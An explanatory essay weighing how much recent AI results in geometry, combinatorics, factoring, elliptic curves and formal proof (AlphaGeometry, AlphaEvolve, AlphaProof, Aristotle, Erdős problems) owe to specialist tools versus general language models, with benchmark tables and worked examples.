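AlphaGeometry's language model was trained only on about 100 million synthetic theorems, with no ordinary English text. To produce them, Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, had the engine derive what it could from them, and traced each result back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point that the theorem did not mention, that point became a training example of what to add. AlphaGeometry therefore combined two specialists, the engine and a language model trained on the engine's output.

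In one comparison, GPT-4, a general model, proposed the points, and the system solved 15 problems. That was one more than the engine solved alone, but ten fewer than the system solved with the specially trained model. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote the proofs itself. These results are from early 2024, and a current general model might propose much better points than GPT-4 did.

### Wu's method and random points

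Later work further reduced the language model's share of the credit. Wu's method, developed in the 1970s, turns geometry into algebra. It gives each point coordinates, so that "AB is perpendicular to CD" becomes the equation (b₁ − a₁)(d₁ − c₁) + (b₂ − a₂)(d₂ − c₂) = 0. It then manipulates these equations to check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems.

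In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran Wu's method on a laptop and solved 15 of the 30 problems, 14 of them in under five seconds each, even though their software could not express four of the 30. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 with no language model. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, bringing their combined total to 27.

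An even simpler substitute for the language model is a program that adds points at random. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, built a deduction engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. It solved 15 problems alone and 25 with the random points. They also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which would lower AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

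Duan and colleagues then wrote better rules for choosing points. Their program calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds such points and tries again, up to 4,096 times. It solved 28 of the 30 problems without a neural network. The hand-written rules in Trinh and colleagues' comparison used fixed patterns and a slower engine, so the seven-problem gap between those rules and AlphaGeometry made a trained model seem more necessary than it was.

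The difference between good and random points is clearer on a larger set of 409 problems. With 2,048 attempts each, adding random points solved 204 problems and using the new rules solved 263, while AlphaGeometry solved 177. AlphaGeometry ran with a much smaller search than in its original test, so it might have done better with more computing power. Even with 8,192 attempts, the new rules solved only 9 of the 65 hardest problems. Choosing points well is still difficult on these problems, and this may be where a capable language model can help most.

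### What changed in AlphaGeometry 2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes improvements to nearly every part of the system. The original formal language could express 66 per cent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the new one can express 88 per cent because it can also describe moving points and sums of angles or distances. On 25 problems, the new engine cut the average running time from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. Several searches with different settings now run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

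The engine can now also recognize that two points with different names are the same point. Suppose lines p and q meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. The language model can contribute the idea of constructing a second point, Y, where p meets the circle. If the engine then proves that Y also lies on q, it can deduce that Y is X, and therefore that X lies on the circle.

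AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems in the original set and 42 of a wider set of 50, compared with 27 of the 50 for its predecessor. The engine alone solved 15 of the 30 and 16 of the 50. AlphaGeometry 2 failed eight problems in the wider set, six of which could not be expressed in its language. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), AlphaGeometry 2 and another system together finished one point below a gold medal at the 2024 IMO.

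| System | Solved (of 30) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original engine alone | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Original engine, points from GPT-4 | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Original engine, hand-written rules | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method alone | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Wu's method and original engine | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
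| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Faster engine, random points | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| Faster engine, better rules | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

AlphaGeometry 2 was less of a hybrid than it sounds. Its new language models use the architecture of Gemini, Google's general model, but Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of them from scratch on about 300 million synthetic theorems. They also took a version of Gemini that had already been trained on ordinary mathematics and trained it further on the same geometry data. On its own, it solved no more problems than a model of the same size trained from scratch, but it proposed somewhat different points, so adding it to the group of models helped a little.

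A general Gemini model had a clearer role in translation. After seeing a few dozen examples, it correctly translated 33 of 44 problems from English into the geometric language. This is useful, but the score of 42 out of 50 does not depend on it, because the researchers prepared the test problems themselves. In both versions of AlphaGeometry, specialist systems did the difficult work, and the engine did most of it. This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that bounded systems can combine into something much stronger than any one of them, but weak evidence about how much a general model gains from a specialist tool, because a general model contributed so little to the result.

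## Is a code interpreter a specialist tool?

AlphaGeometry's engine is clearly a specialist tool, because it can only do geometry. A code interpreter is harder to classify, because it runs programs on any subject, but those programs may call software that experts have spent decades improving. The classification matters because most current agents have an interpreter. If it counts as a specialist tool, nearly every strong result from an agent is a result from a hybrid; otherwise, many of those results come from a general model with a tool for fast calculation.

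### Two programs for one problem

Suppose that three couriers must each deliver one of three parcels, and we know how many minutes each courier would need for each parcel. We want the assignment with the lowest total. A model could write this program in Python:

```python
from itertools import permutations

minutes = [[9, 4, 7],   # courier 0
           [6, 3, 8],   # courier 1
           [5, 8, 6]]   # courier 2

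def total(parcels):
    return sum(minutes[c][parcels[c]] for c in range(3))

print(min(permutations(range(3)), key=total))
```

The program tries all six assignments and prints (2, 1, 0). Python counts from zero, so courier 0 takes parcel 2, courier 1 takes parcel 1 and courier 2 takes parcel 0, for a total of 7 + 3 + 5 = 15 minutes. The model supplied the whole method and used the interpreter only for the arithmetic.

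With the same table of minutes, the model could instead write this:

```python
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

couriers, parcels = linear_sum_assignment(minutes)
print(parcels)
```

This program gives the same answer, but its method comes from SciPy, a free library of scientific software, and descends from research on assignment problems that goes back to the 1950s. The choice of method hardly matters for three couriers. For 20, the first program would have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take about 77,000 years at a million per second. SciPy's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of couriers, so it finishes in a fraction of a second.

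The best argument that an interpreter is not a specialist tool is that it has to receive the method as input. A chess engine already contains a way of choosing a move and needs only the position, whereas an interpreter has no method for chess or any other task until someone gives it a program. However, a Python program can start the chess engine Stockfish, and a model that uses Stockfish through Python depends on the engine just as much as a model with a dedicated chess tool.

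Both arguments are right, but about different things. An interpreter by itself is a general tool. When a program depends on a library solver, the library is the specialist tool and the interpreter only provides access to it. A record of tool calls would show one call to Python for either courier program, so researchers have to read the programs to tell which kind of system they are studying.

Programs also vary in how much they depend on a library. Without SciPy, a capable model could probably write an efficient assignment algorithm from memory in a page of code. In that case, SciPy saves some effort and reduces the risk of mistakes, but supplies nothing the model lacked. Rewriting Z3 would be a far bigger job. Recalling an algorithm that mathematicians devised shouldn't count as using a specialist tool, because then anything learned from books would count and every educated person would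 be a hybrid.

### What scores with tools measure

Developers often publish a model's scores on the same test with and without tools. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. The model scored 37.5 per cent without tools and 45.8 per cent with web search and code execution. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, it scored 95.0 per cent without tools and 100 per cent with code execution.

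The AIME result isolates the interpreter's effect, but the exam result doesn't, since a search engine can supply facts that no program could calculate. Tools removed 13 per cent of failures on the exam (8.3 of 62.5 points) and all of them on the AIME. On MathConstraint, the newer set of combinatorial problems described earlier, Python and solvers removed 42 per cent of GPT-5.5's failures (14.0 of 33.1 points). An interpreter helps most when a model knows what to calculate but can't do the calculation reliably in words. Many exam questions are hard because they require obscure knowledge.

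None of these comparisons separates the effect of the interpreter from that of its libraries. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote plain loops on MathConstraint, so at least some of its gain probably came from programs like the first courier program, in which the model supplies the method. That part of the gain is not evidence that general models need specialists.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A model's score can also change greatly without any specialist tool. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent, but scored 70.3 per cent under the standard harness of ARC Prize, which runs the test.

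ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups, using an earlier version of the model. A game takes many moves, and the harness sends the model a series of requests. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read. This harness shortens long conversations through compaction so that the model can still use its earlier work.

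OpenAI had already tried both features on an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | ARC Prize |
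| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | Faisal |

The first row understates the effect because it compares GPT-6 Astra's best results under each harness, which came from different settings. With reasoning effort set to "high" in both, the model scored 54.8 per cent for $40,705 under the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for $18,817 with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that the model still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none".

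ARC Prize publishes both scores, labelled by harness, and describes both of GPT-6 Astra's as the best so far. It uses the standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. Constantin notes that many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness.

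The harness seems to explain less of the higher score than Constantin's title suggests. The adapter contains no solver and no information about the games. It gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, which the standard harness throws away. Under the standard harness, the model is like a person who forgets everything between moves except a page of notes. That setup is reasonable for comparing models from different companies, but it is a poor test of what a general model can do without specialist help.

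An interpreter can supply this kind of memory too. Faisal describes a system, from Alexis Fox and co-authors' winning paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, in which a model can use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did. The code in such a system retrieves information for the model but doesn't solve the puzzles itself.

These results fit poorly with the services picture. Drexler expected a separate service to train a new model for an unfamiliar task, but GPT-6 Astra learned each game while playing it. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The games are small and have clear rules, though, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

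ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a compact shorthand for tracking the pieces and planning moves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, calls this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but warns that nobody knows how robust the ability is. He may be right about symbols, but the general model devised this small specialist notation without an engineer supplying it, which is what Gwern's argument would lead us to expect.

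### AlphaEvolve

GPT-6 Astra's shorthand is of no use once the game ends. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses general models to write programs that people keep. A person starts it off with a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the results. The system then repeats the same steps many times:

1. The harness picks an earlier program from an archive and puts it into a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
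2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
3. The harness runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The program joins the archive if it is promising, and later prompts can build on it.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. The textbook method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and works for complex numbers. The problem suits the loop because a computer can check that a proposed method is correct and count its multiplications.

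Google has also used some of the programs. It reported that one of them, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers on average 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing capacity. Another sped up part of the code for training Gemini and cut total training time by 1 per cent, so a general model had slightly improved the training of general models.

The archive probably matters less than the name AlphaEvolve suggests, since Xu and colleagues and Gideoni and colleagues found that simpler methods did about as well as systems like it at equal cost. The general model and the scoring program are harder to do without. People write the scoring program, so they decide what counts as a better answer. The finished product is a specialist in the full sense, because it does one job and no longer needs the language model. AlphaEvolve therefore turns general ability into specialist tools, so the services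 picture could hold even if all the skill starts out in one general model.

### Factoring with borrowed software

In AlphaEvolve's loop, the model usually improves a fairly short program. In September 2026, agents worked on a much larger piece of specialist software to help factor RSA numbers, which are products of two large primes. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering the primes from the product. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes two factoring records that surpassed one from 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit (260-digit) number with help from the company's agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit (270-digit) number with Claude.

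Such records use the general number field sieve, the standard method for very large numbers, which looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. For 35, one such pair is 12² and 2², whose difference is 140, or 4 × 35. That difference also equals (12 − 2) × (12 + 2), or 10 × 14. The number 10 shares the factor 5 with 35, and 14 shares the factor 7, so 35 = 5 × 7. The sieve finds such pairs by collecting and combining an enormous number of smaller relations. A program that only tried possible divisors would have more than 10¹³⁴ of them to test for Weis's number.

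Claude started from CADO-NFS, so it did not have to invent or program the sieve. SciTechDaily describes CADO-NFS as free software from a team at the French research institute Inria in Nancy, and researchers had used it for the 2020 record. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Claude adapted CADO-NFS to run on graphics chips (GPUs) and managed the computation on up to 2,048 of them while they were otherwise idle. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the total at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of about 1,100 chips. The sieve itself did not become meaningfully faster.

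Most of the mathematical skill in this record therefore came from specialists. Claude contributed engineering that would otherwise have taken skilled programmers, and Anthropic contributed many chips. The first record was also nearly within reach. Emmanuel Thomé, an Inria researcher who worked on the 2020 record, told Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that factoring Lu's number should take roughly three times as much computation as the previous record, and called it "certainly feasible". In the same article, published the day after Lu's announcement, Hall wrote that Lu seemed to have used no AI but noted conflicting reports from Devin's account, so even people following such a record closely may not know at first how much an agent did.

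Nobody has reported what Claude could do here without CADO-NFS. The sieve is published, so a model might be able to write a working version from scratch. But a version good enough to set a record would need many refinements that the Inria team worked out over years. That makes CADO-NFS a much better example of a specialist tool than SciPy's assignment function, even though a model uses both by writing and running code.

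### Elliptic curves and a borrowed idea

The search for unusual elliptic curves relied more on a specialist's idea than on a specialist's program. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians study its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One rational point on this curve is (3, 5), because 27 − 2 = 25. The line that just touches the curve there meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another rational point. Repeating such steps produces all the others from that one starting point. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points it needs, so this curve has rank 1.

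High ranks are very rare. Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* credits Claude, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell, for a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Checking such a claim is far easier than finding the curve. The later curve's public entry, *curve #302* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, lists 31 independent points that anyone can test.

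All the record curves since then have come from the same surface. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Elkies discovered in 2006 that slicing this surface in the right way produces curves of high rank. AI has helped people find thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31, and three of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, a chip engineer who studies number theory in his spare time, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. The mathematician Andrej Dujella told the magazine that AI now really takes part in the search, but a human constructed the surface behind the records two decades ago.

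Epoch AI had listed rank 30 as an open problem in the hope that an AI solution would come from a useful new idea, but the solution seems not to have come from one. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, half-expected a new record every week if someone had a secret method, but the records stopped at 32. Li has gone a little beyond Elkies's work by finding several other similarly productive surfaces, though it is unclear how much of that was due to AI.

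Elkies's technique is a published idea, not a program, so it is not a specialist tool in the sense used here. Anyone could have used it in the past twenty years, but using it well required someone to write fast search programs and run them on a huge scale. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, says that Alpöge and Howell, who know the field well, used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt. If so, Claude did much of the work of turning a known idea into a successful search, which is what supporters of the general-agent picture expect. We can't tell how far the same people would have got with more computing power but without Claude.

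### Who builds the tools?

Drexler can explain all of these cases, because his model includes a service that develops new services. AlphaEvolve fits that description best. People set a bounded objective, a separate process develops the program, and engineers can inspect and test it before anyone uses it. This gives some support to the services picture, because Google had a general model available and still used it to produce narrow programs for its data centres.

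The factoring record is more mixed evidence. The same agent adapted the tool and then ran it in one project, so development was not separate from use. But a person chose the goal, and the tool came from a specialist team. The clearest case for the general-agent picture is ordinary use of an interpreter, in which a model writes a short program, runs it once and discards it.

Models that write their own tools during a task are evidence against Drexler's claim that a general agent would gain little over separately developed services, at least for small tools. Drexler could still call writing such a tool a very small service, because the tool delivers a bounded result in bounded time. But that description is less informative than his claim about general agents. Every program that finishes fits it, so no program can be evidence for it.

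For larger tools, the evidence points the other way for now. Agents set the factoring record by starting with CADO-NFS, and those that solved combinatorial problems often started with Z3. A better test would compare the same model with and without the usual libraries in its interpreter, allow equal spending on both, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. A shrinking gap would support Shah's forecast that general systems overtake specialists. Models would still have reason to use libraries, because even one that could rewrite CADO-NFS perfectly would save money by downloading it.

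## What do specialist provers owe to general models?

In most of the hybrids described so far, a general model calls a specialist tool. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, by contrast, the main component is a trained prover, and a general model supplies it with problems. Harmonic's Aristotle combines the two more closely by alternating between arguments in English and proofs in Lean. In January 2026 Aristotle also formalized arguments from a separate general model, GPT-5.2 Pro, and together they solved several Erdős problems. How to divide the credit in each case depends partly on whether the system could have existed without the general model, and whether the general model could have produced the same result at the time without the prover.

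### A million problems for AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company made up for a shortage of formal problems by training Gemini to translate problems from English into Lean. Chen and Jiang's *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Gemini turned about one million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements. Gemini translated only the problems, so AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself.

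The translations did not all have to be accurate. Chen and Jiang point out that a mistranslated problem is still a valid Lean statement, which AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For example, if the translation of "Show that every prime greater than 2 is odd" leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false, but AlphaProof still gets useful practice by disproving it with the counterexample 2. The prover learns almost nothing from some other mistakes, such as requiring a number to be both even and odd, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

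Accurate translation matters far more when somebody wants the answer to one particular problem. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) describes an attempt to automatically translate 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science into Lean. Only 221 (55.5 per cent) produced a statement that Lean accepted and that passed automated checks of its meaning, and some of those may still be wrong because no expert has reviewed them all. These problems are much harder to state than school exercises, so the figure probably understates how well Gemini translated problems for AlphaProof. But even established test sets contain mistranslations. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, that found systematic differences between the English and Lean versions.

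### How AlphaProof finds a proof

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is Lean's list of goals still to be proved, with the facts available for each. A move is a Lean tactic. Lean runs it and returns either a new position or an error.

Each move subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts. Suppose one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into P and Q. If P then takes three more moves and Q takes five, the score is −(1 + 5) = −6.

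A neural network reads the position and gives a probability for each tactic it might try next, along with an estimate of the final score. Chen and Jiang describe its training in stages. The network first learns to predict code and mathematical text, as any language model does. It then learns to imitate the steps in human-written proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Finally, it practises on the translated problems.

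The network's first guesses are often wrong, so AlphaProof combines them with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero. The search follows a promising line to a position it has not yet explored, tries several tactics there, estimates the resulting positions and uses these estimates to update every earlier position on the line. To choose a line, it uses a rule similar to AlphaZero's, which adds a bonus to each tactic's average result so far:

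bonus = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the tactic, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the tactic there, and c is a constant. If c = 1 and N = 100, a tactic with P = 0.5 and n = 99 gets a bonus of 0.5 × 10/100 = 0.05, while an untried tactic with P = 0.1 gets 0.1 × 10/1 = 1. The search therefore eventually tries tactics to which the network gives a low probability.

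If a tactic leaves several goals, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so it starts with the one that looks hardest. Proving the easy half of "P and Q" is pointless if it can't prove the other half.

During training, a scheduler favours problems that AlphaProof has never solved or solves only sometimes, and allows more search on those AlphaProof keeps failing to solve. Every proof or disproof that Lean accepts becomes training data for the network. Because Lean checks each one, the network never learns from a false proof, however long it trains without supervision.

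For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. A language model writes these variants, for example by dropping a condition or generalizing the statement, and AlphaProof practises on them until it can solve the original. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, call this Test-Time RL (reinforcement learning) and put the number of variants in the millions. Chen and Jiang write that Test-Time RL often finds approaches that the system misses even after days of ordinary searching. If so, part of the gain comes from the extra learning and not only from the extra computing time.

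### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, so together they scored 28 of 42 points. A gold medal required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

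The score is equivalent to a silver medal, but the conditions were different. Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind reports that its systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. People also translated all six problems into formal language beforehand.

Gemini's translator therefore had no part in the contest, but a general model did read the problems. Many olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a Lean theorem has to state the answer. Problem 2, for instance, asks for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and the Lean version states that (1, 1) is the only such pair. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, a reader quotes the research paper's explanation of where these answers came from. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access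 to Python, propose hundreds of candidate answers for four problems, including all three that AlphaProof solved. The candidates included the right answer for all four problems.

Suggesting the answer was a real contribution, but usually a small part of the work. Trying small numbers is enough to suggest (1, 1), while proving that no other pair works takes olympiad-level mathematics. AlphaProof found all the proof steps.

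### Could AlphaProof have existed without Gemini?

Removing the translator from the finished system on the day of the contest would not change the score. This ablation would therefore not measure the contribution of Gemini's translations, even though AlphaProof acquired almost all of its ability by practising on them. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to retrain the prover on problems from another source.

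People could have written some of AlphaProof's formal problems by hand. If one person can translate ten problems a day, a hundred people could translate a million in under three years, though they would produce one version of each problem instead of 80. A computer could also generate problems, as AlphaGeometry's developers did by drawing random diagrams. That works well for olympiad geometry because it has a small vocabulary, but most random statements about algebra or number theory would be trivial or pointless. AlphaProof could probably have existed without a general model, but it would have come later, cost more or been weaker.

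*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes AlphaProof's prover as a separate network from the translator that also began as a pretrained language model. Even if people had translated a million problems by hand, AlphaProof would still have depended on methods that researchers had developed for general models. Barnett expected specialists to be made from general models because specialists are cheaper to run, but AlphaProof's prover began as a pretrained model because a network already trained on a lot of mathematics and code is a better starting point.

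Gemini probably could not have scored 28 points by itself in July 2024. Google DeepMind also tried a system based on Gemini that reasoned in English on the same problems. The company called the results promising but announced no score, and it would surely have announced one that matched AlphaProof's. Liu recounts that a year later, in July 2025, a version of Gemini and a general reasoning model from OpenAI each scored 35 points with proofs in English.

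In 2024, then, the result depended on a specialist. The system's design also closely fits Drexler's account. His main example of a bounded service was a translator with very broad knowledge, and Gemini's job was to translate. A separate process used the translations to develop a prover for one narrow task, and people could inspect the Lean statements and proofs that passed between the parts.

### Aristotle

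Harmonic's system, described in *Aristotle* (2025), solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with machine-checked proofs. Like AlphaProof, it has a trained prover that searches for Lean proofs one step at a time, and a separate solver handles geometry. The main difference is that Aristotle also reasons in English while it works on a problem.

A language model is given a theorem in Lean and writes a proof in English. It then breaks the proof into lemmas, which are smaller results that build on one another, and translates their statements into Lean. If Lean reports errors, the model corrects the translations. The prover then tries to prove each lemma and then the theorem, using the lemmas it has already proved. If it can't prove the theorem, the model revises the list of lemmas based on which ones were proved, and the process repeats.

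Translation errors matter much less here than when a person wants a problem formalized. A lemma the model mistranslates may be false or useless, but it cannot make the final result wrong, because the main theorem stays fixed and Lean checks the whole proof. Only the main theorem has to be translated correctly, and Harmonic's staff did that by hand for the contest. Where a problem asked for an answer, a language model with programming tools proposed candidates, much as Gemini had done for AlphaProof.

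The English proofs can be wrong and still be useful. Problem 4 was about infinite sequences of positive whole numbers. According to Aristotle's English argument, a certain sequence becomes strictly decreasing (every term is smaller than the one before), which is possible only if it eventually becomes constant. But a constant sequence isn't strictly decreasing. The argument had confused strictly decreasing sequences with ones that never rise but can stay level, such as 9, 6, 6, 6. Lean rejected this reasoning, and the final proof fixed the mistake while keeping the main ideas.

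Harmonic reports that the lemma loop did meaningfully better than the prover's search alone. Harmonic also retrained the prover on its own attempts during the contest, as AlphaProof's developers had done. Before the contest, a prover retrained this way had solved difficult problems that the original prover missed with the same amount of search. Both comparisons suggest that the lemma loop and the retraining matter, but Harmonic gives no figures for the gains, so their contributions can't be quantified as the contribution of AlphaGeometry's engine can.

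Aristotle could not have existed in anything like this form without general language models. Its prover starts from a pretrained one, and much of its method consists of asking for proofs in English. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's general models solved the same five problems in English that month without Aristotle. By 2025, then, the prover no longer had a higher score at the IMO, but its proofs were more certain because Lean had checked them, while people had to grade the others. That is a good reason to want a prover, since *Aristotle* argues that checking a complicated proof in English can be almost as hard for a person as writing one.

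### Erdős problem 728

The January 2026 results attracted attention because many Erdős problems are still open, whereas Olympiad problems have known solutions. Erdős Problem 728 is about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It asks how large k = a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × k!. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, then k = 2, and 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!, which is 12 times as large.

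Sothanaphan (2026) describes how the problem was solved in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January Kevin Barreto, who was operating both systems, announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. But the website's statement of the problem was vague. If a and b can be very large, for instance, there are easy examples with an enormous k, which is presumably not what Erdős had in mind. Participants in the website's forum discussed what he had meant and decided that Barreto's version was only a partial solution. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on. It gave an extended argument, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

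The theorem is that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many examples with k between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, even if a and b must both lie well inside the range from 0 to n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the condition becomes that the binomial coefficient (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m).

A nineteenth-century theorem by Ernst Kummer makes this easier to check: the number of times a prime p divides (2m choose m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. If m is 5, the sum in binary is 101 + 101, which has two carries, and 2 divides (10 choose 5) = 252 exactly twice. The proof needs a number m that gives many carries in every prime base up to 2k, while none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. A counting argument shows that, for large M, the numbers that fail either condition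 are too few to fill the interval from M to 2M, so at least one number in it works.

Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI without human help. That description applies only to the mathematics, because people still had to decide what the problem was. A better proof from GPT-5.2 Pro or Lean could not have settled that.

### Solutions that were not new

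A correct proof can also repeat something mathematicians already know. According to Liu, Erdős problem 397, another of the January successes, turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that selected China's IMO team. Lean could not detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether someone has already proved the theorem.

For problem 728, a forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched the literature and found none. The method was less new than the result, because Carl Pomerance had used similar ideas in a 2015 paper. When forum participants asked him about the proof, he replied on 11 January that a modification of his own argument should give a similar theorem. He then wrote up the modified argument, which gave slightly stronger results in places. One of his steps was identical to a lemma in the AI proof.

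AI systems also solved problems 729 and 401, on 10 and 11 January. But small changes to the argument for problem 728 solve both, so the three results are closer to one success than three independent ones. Liu reports that mathematicians generally regard the January results as relatively easy to obtain.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind study of AI solutions to Erdős problems, in which only 13 of 200 candidate solutions (6.5 per cent) were "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* argues that formal proofs close this gap between candidate and correct solutions. Requiring them would remove the invalid proofs, a great help to anyone with 200 candidates to read, but a valid proof of the wrong version of a problem would still get through, as Barreto's first proof did.

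### When the prover changes the argument

A later case suggests that Aristotle can do more than translate finished arguments into Lean. If translation were all it did, nearly all the credit for the Erdős results would belong to GPT-5.2 Pro. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes the later case, a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalized. After the formalization was complete, the mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft. One step needed a map that never sends two different inputs to the same output, but ChatGPT's map sometimes did.

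They were puzzled, because Lean had accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with a similar one that worked. They used Aristotle's map in the published paper. Without the prover, they might have published a false proof or had to find the repair themselves.

The same thing could have happened with problem 728, but it would be hard to tell, because Sothanaphan wrote the published explanation from a later Lean proof. Another participant, Boris Alexeev, had obtained that proof by running Aristotle again to simplify the first one. Comparing GPT-5.2 Pro's original argument with the first Lean proof step by step would show how much Aristotle added.

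Aristotle can also find proofs without a separate general model. *Positivity and negativity for $h$-bases for $n$* (October 2026), a number theory paper, credits it with discovering and checking the first proofs of some of the paper's results. One author then studied those proofs, asked Aristotle to clarify them and developed new ones that borrowed some of its methods. Another author works at Harmonic, so people who know the system well chose this case.

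Harmonic had built Aristotle the year before, so building it did not require GPT-5.2 Pro, although it did require a pretrained language model. It is uncertain whether Aristotle could have solved problem 728 alone in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro probably could have solved it without Aristotle, because it had already written an argument when Aristotle began, and the finished proof is short enough for a mathematician to check by hand. Someone would then have had to check the argument and repair it if necessary.

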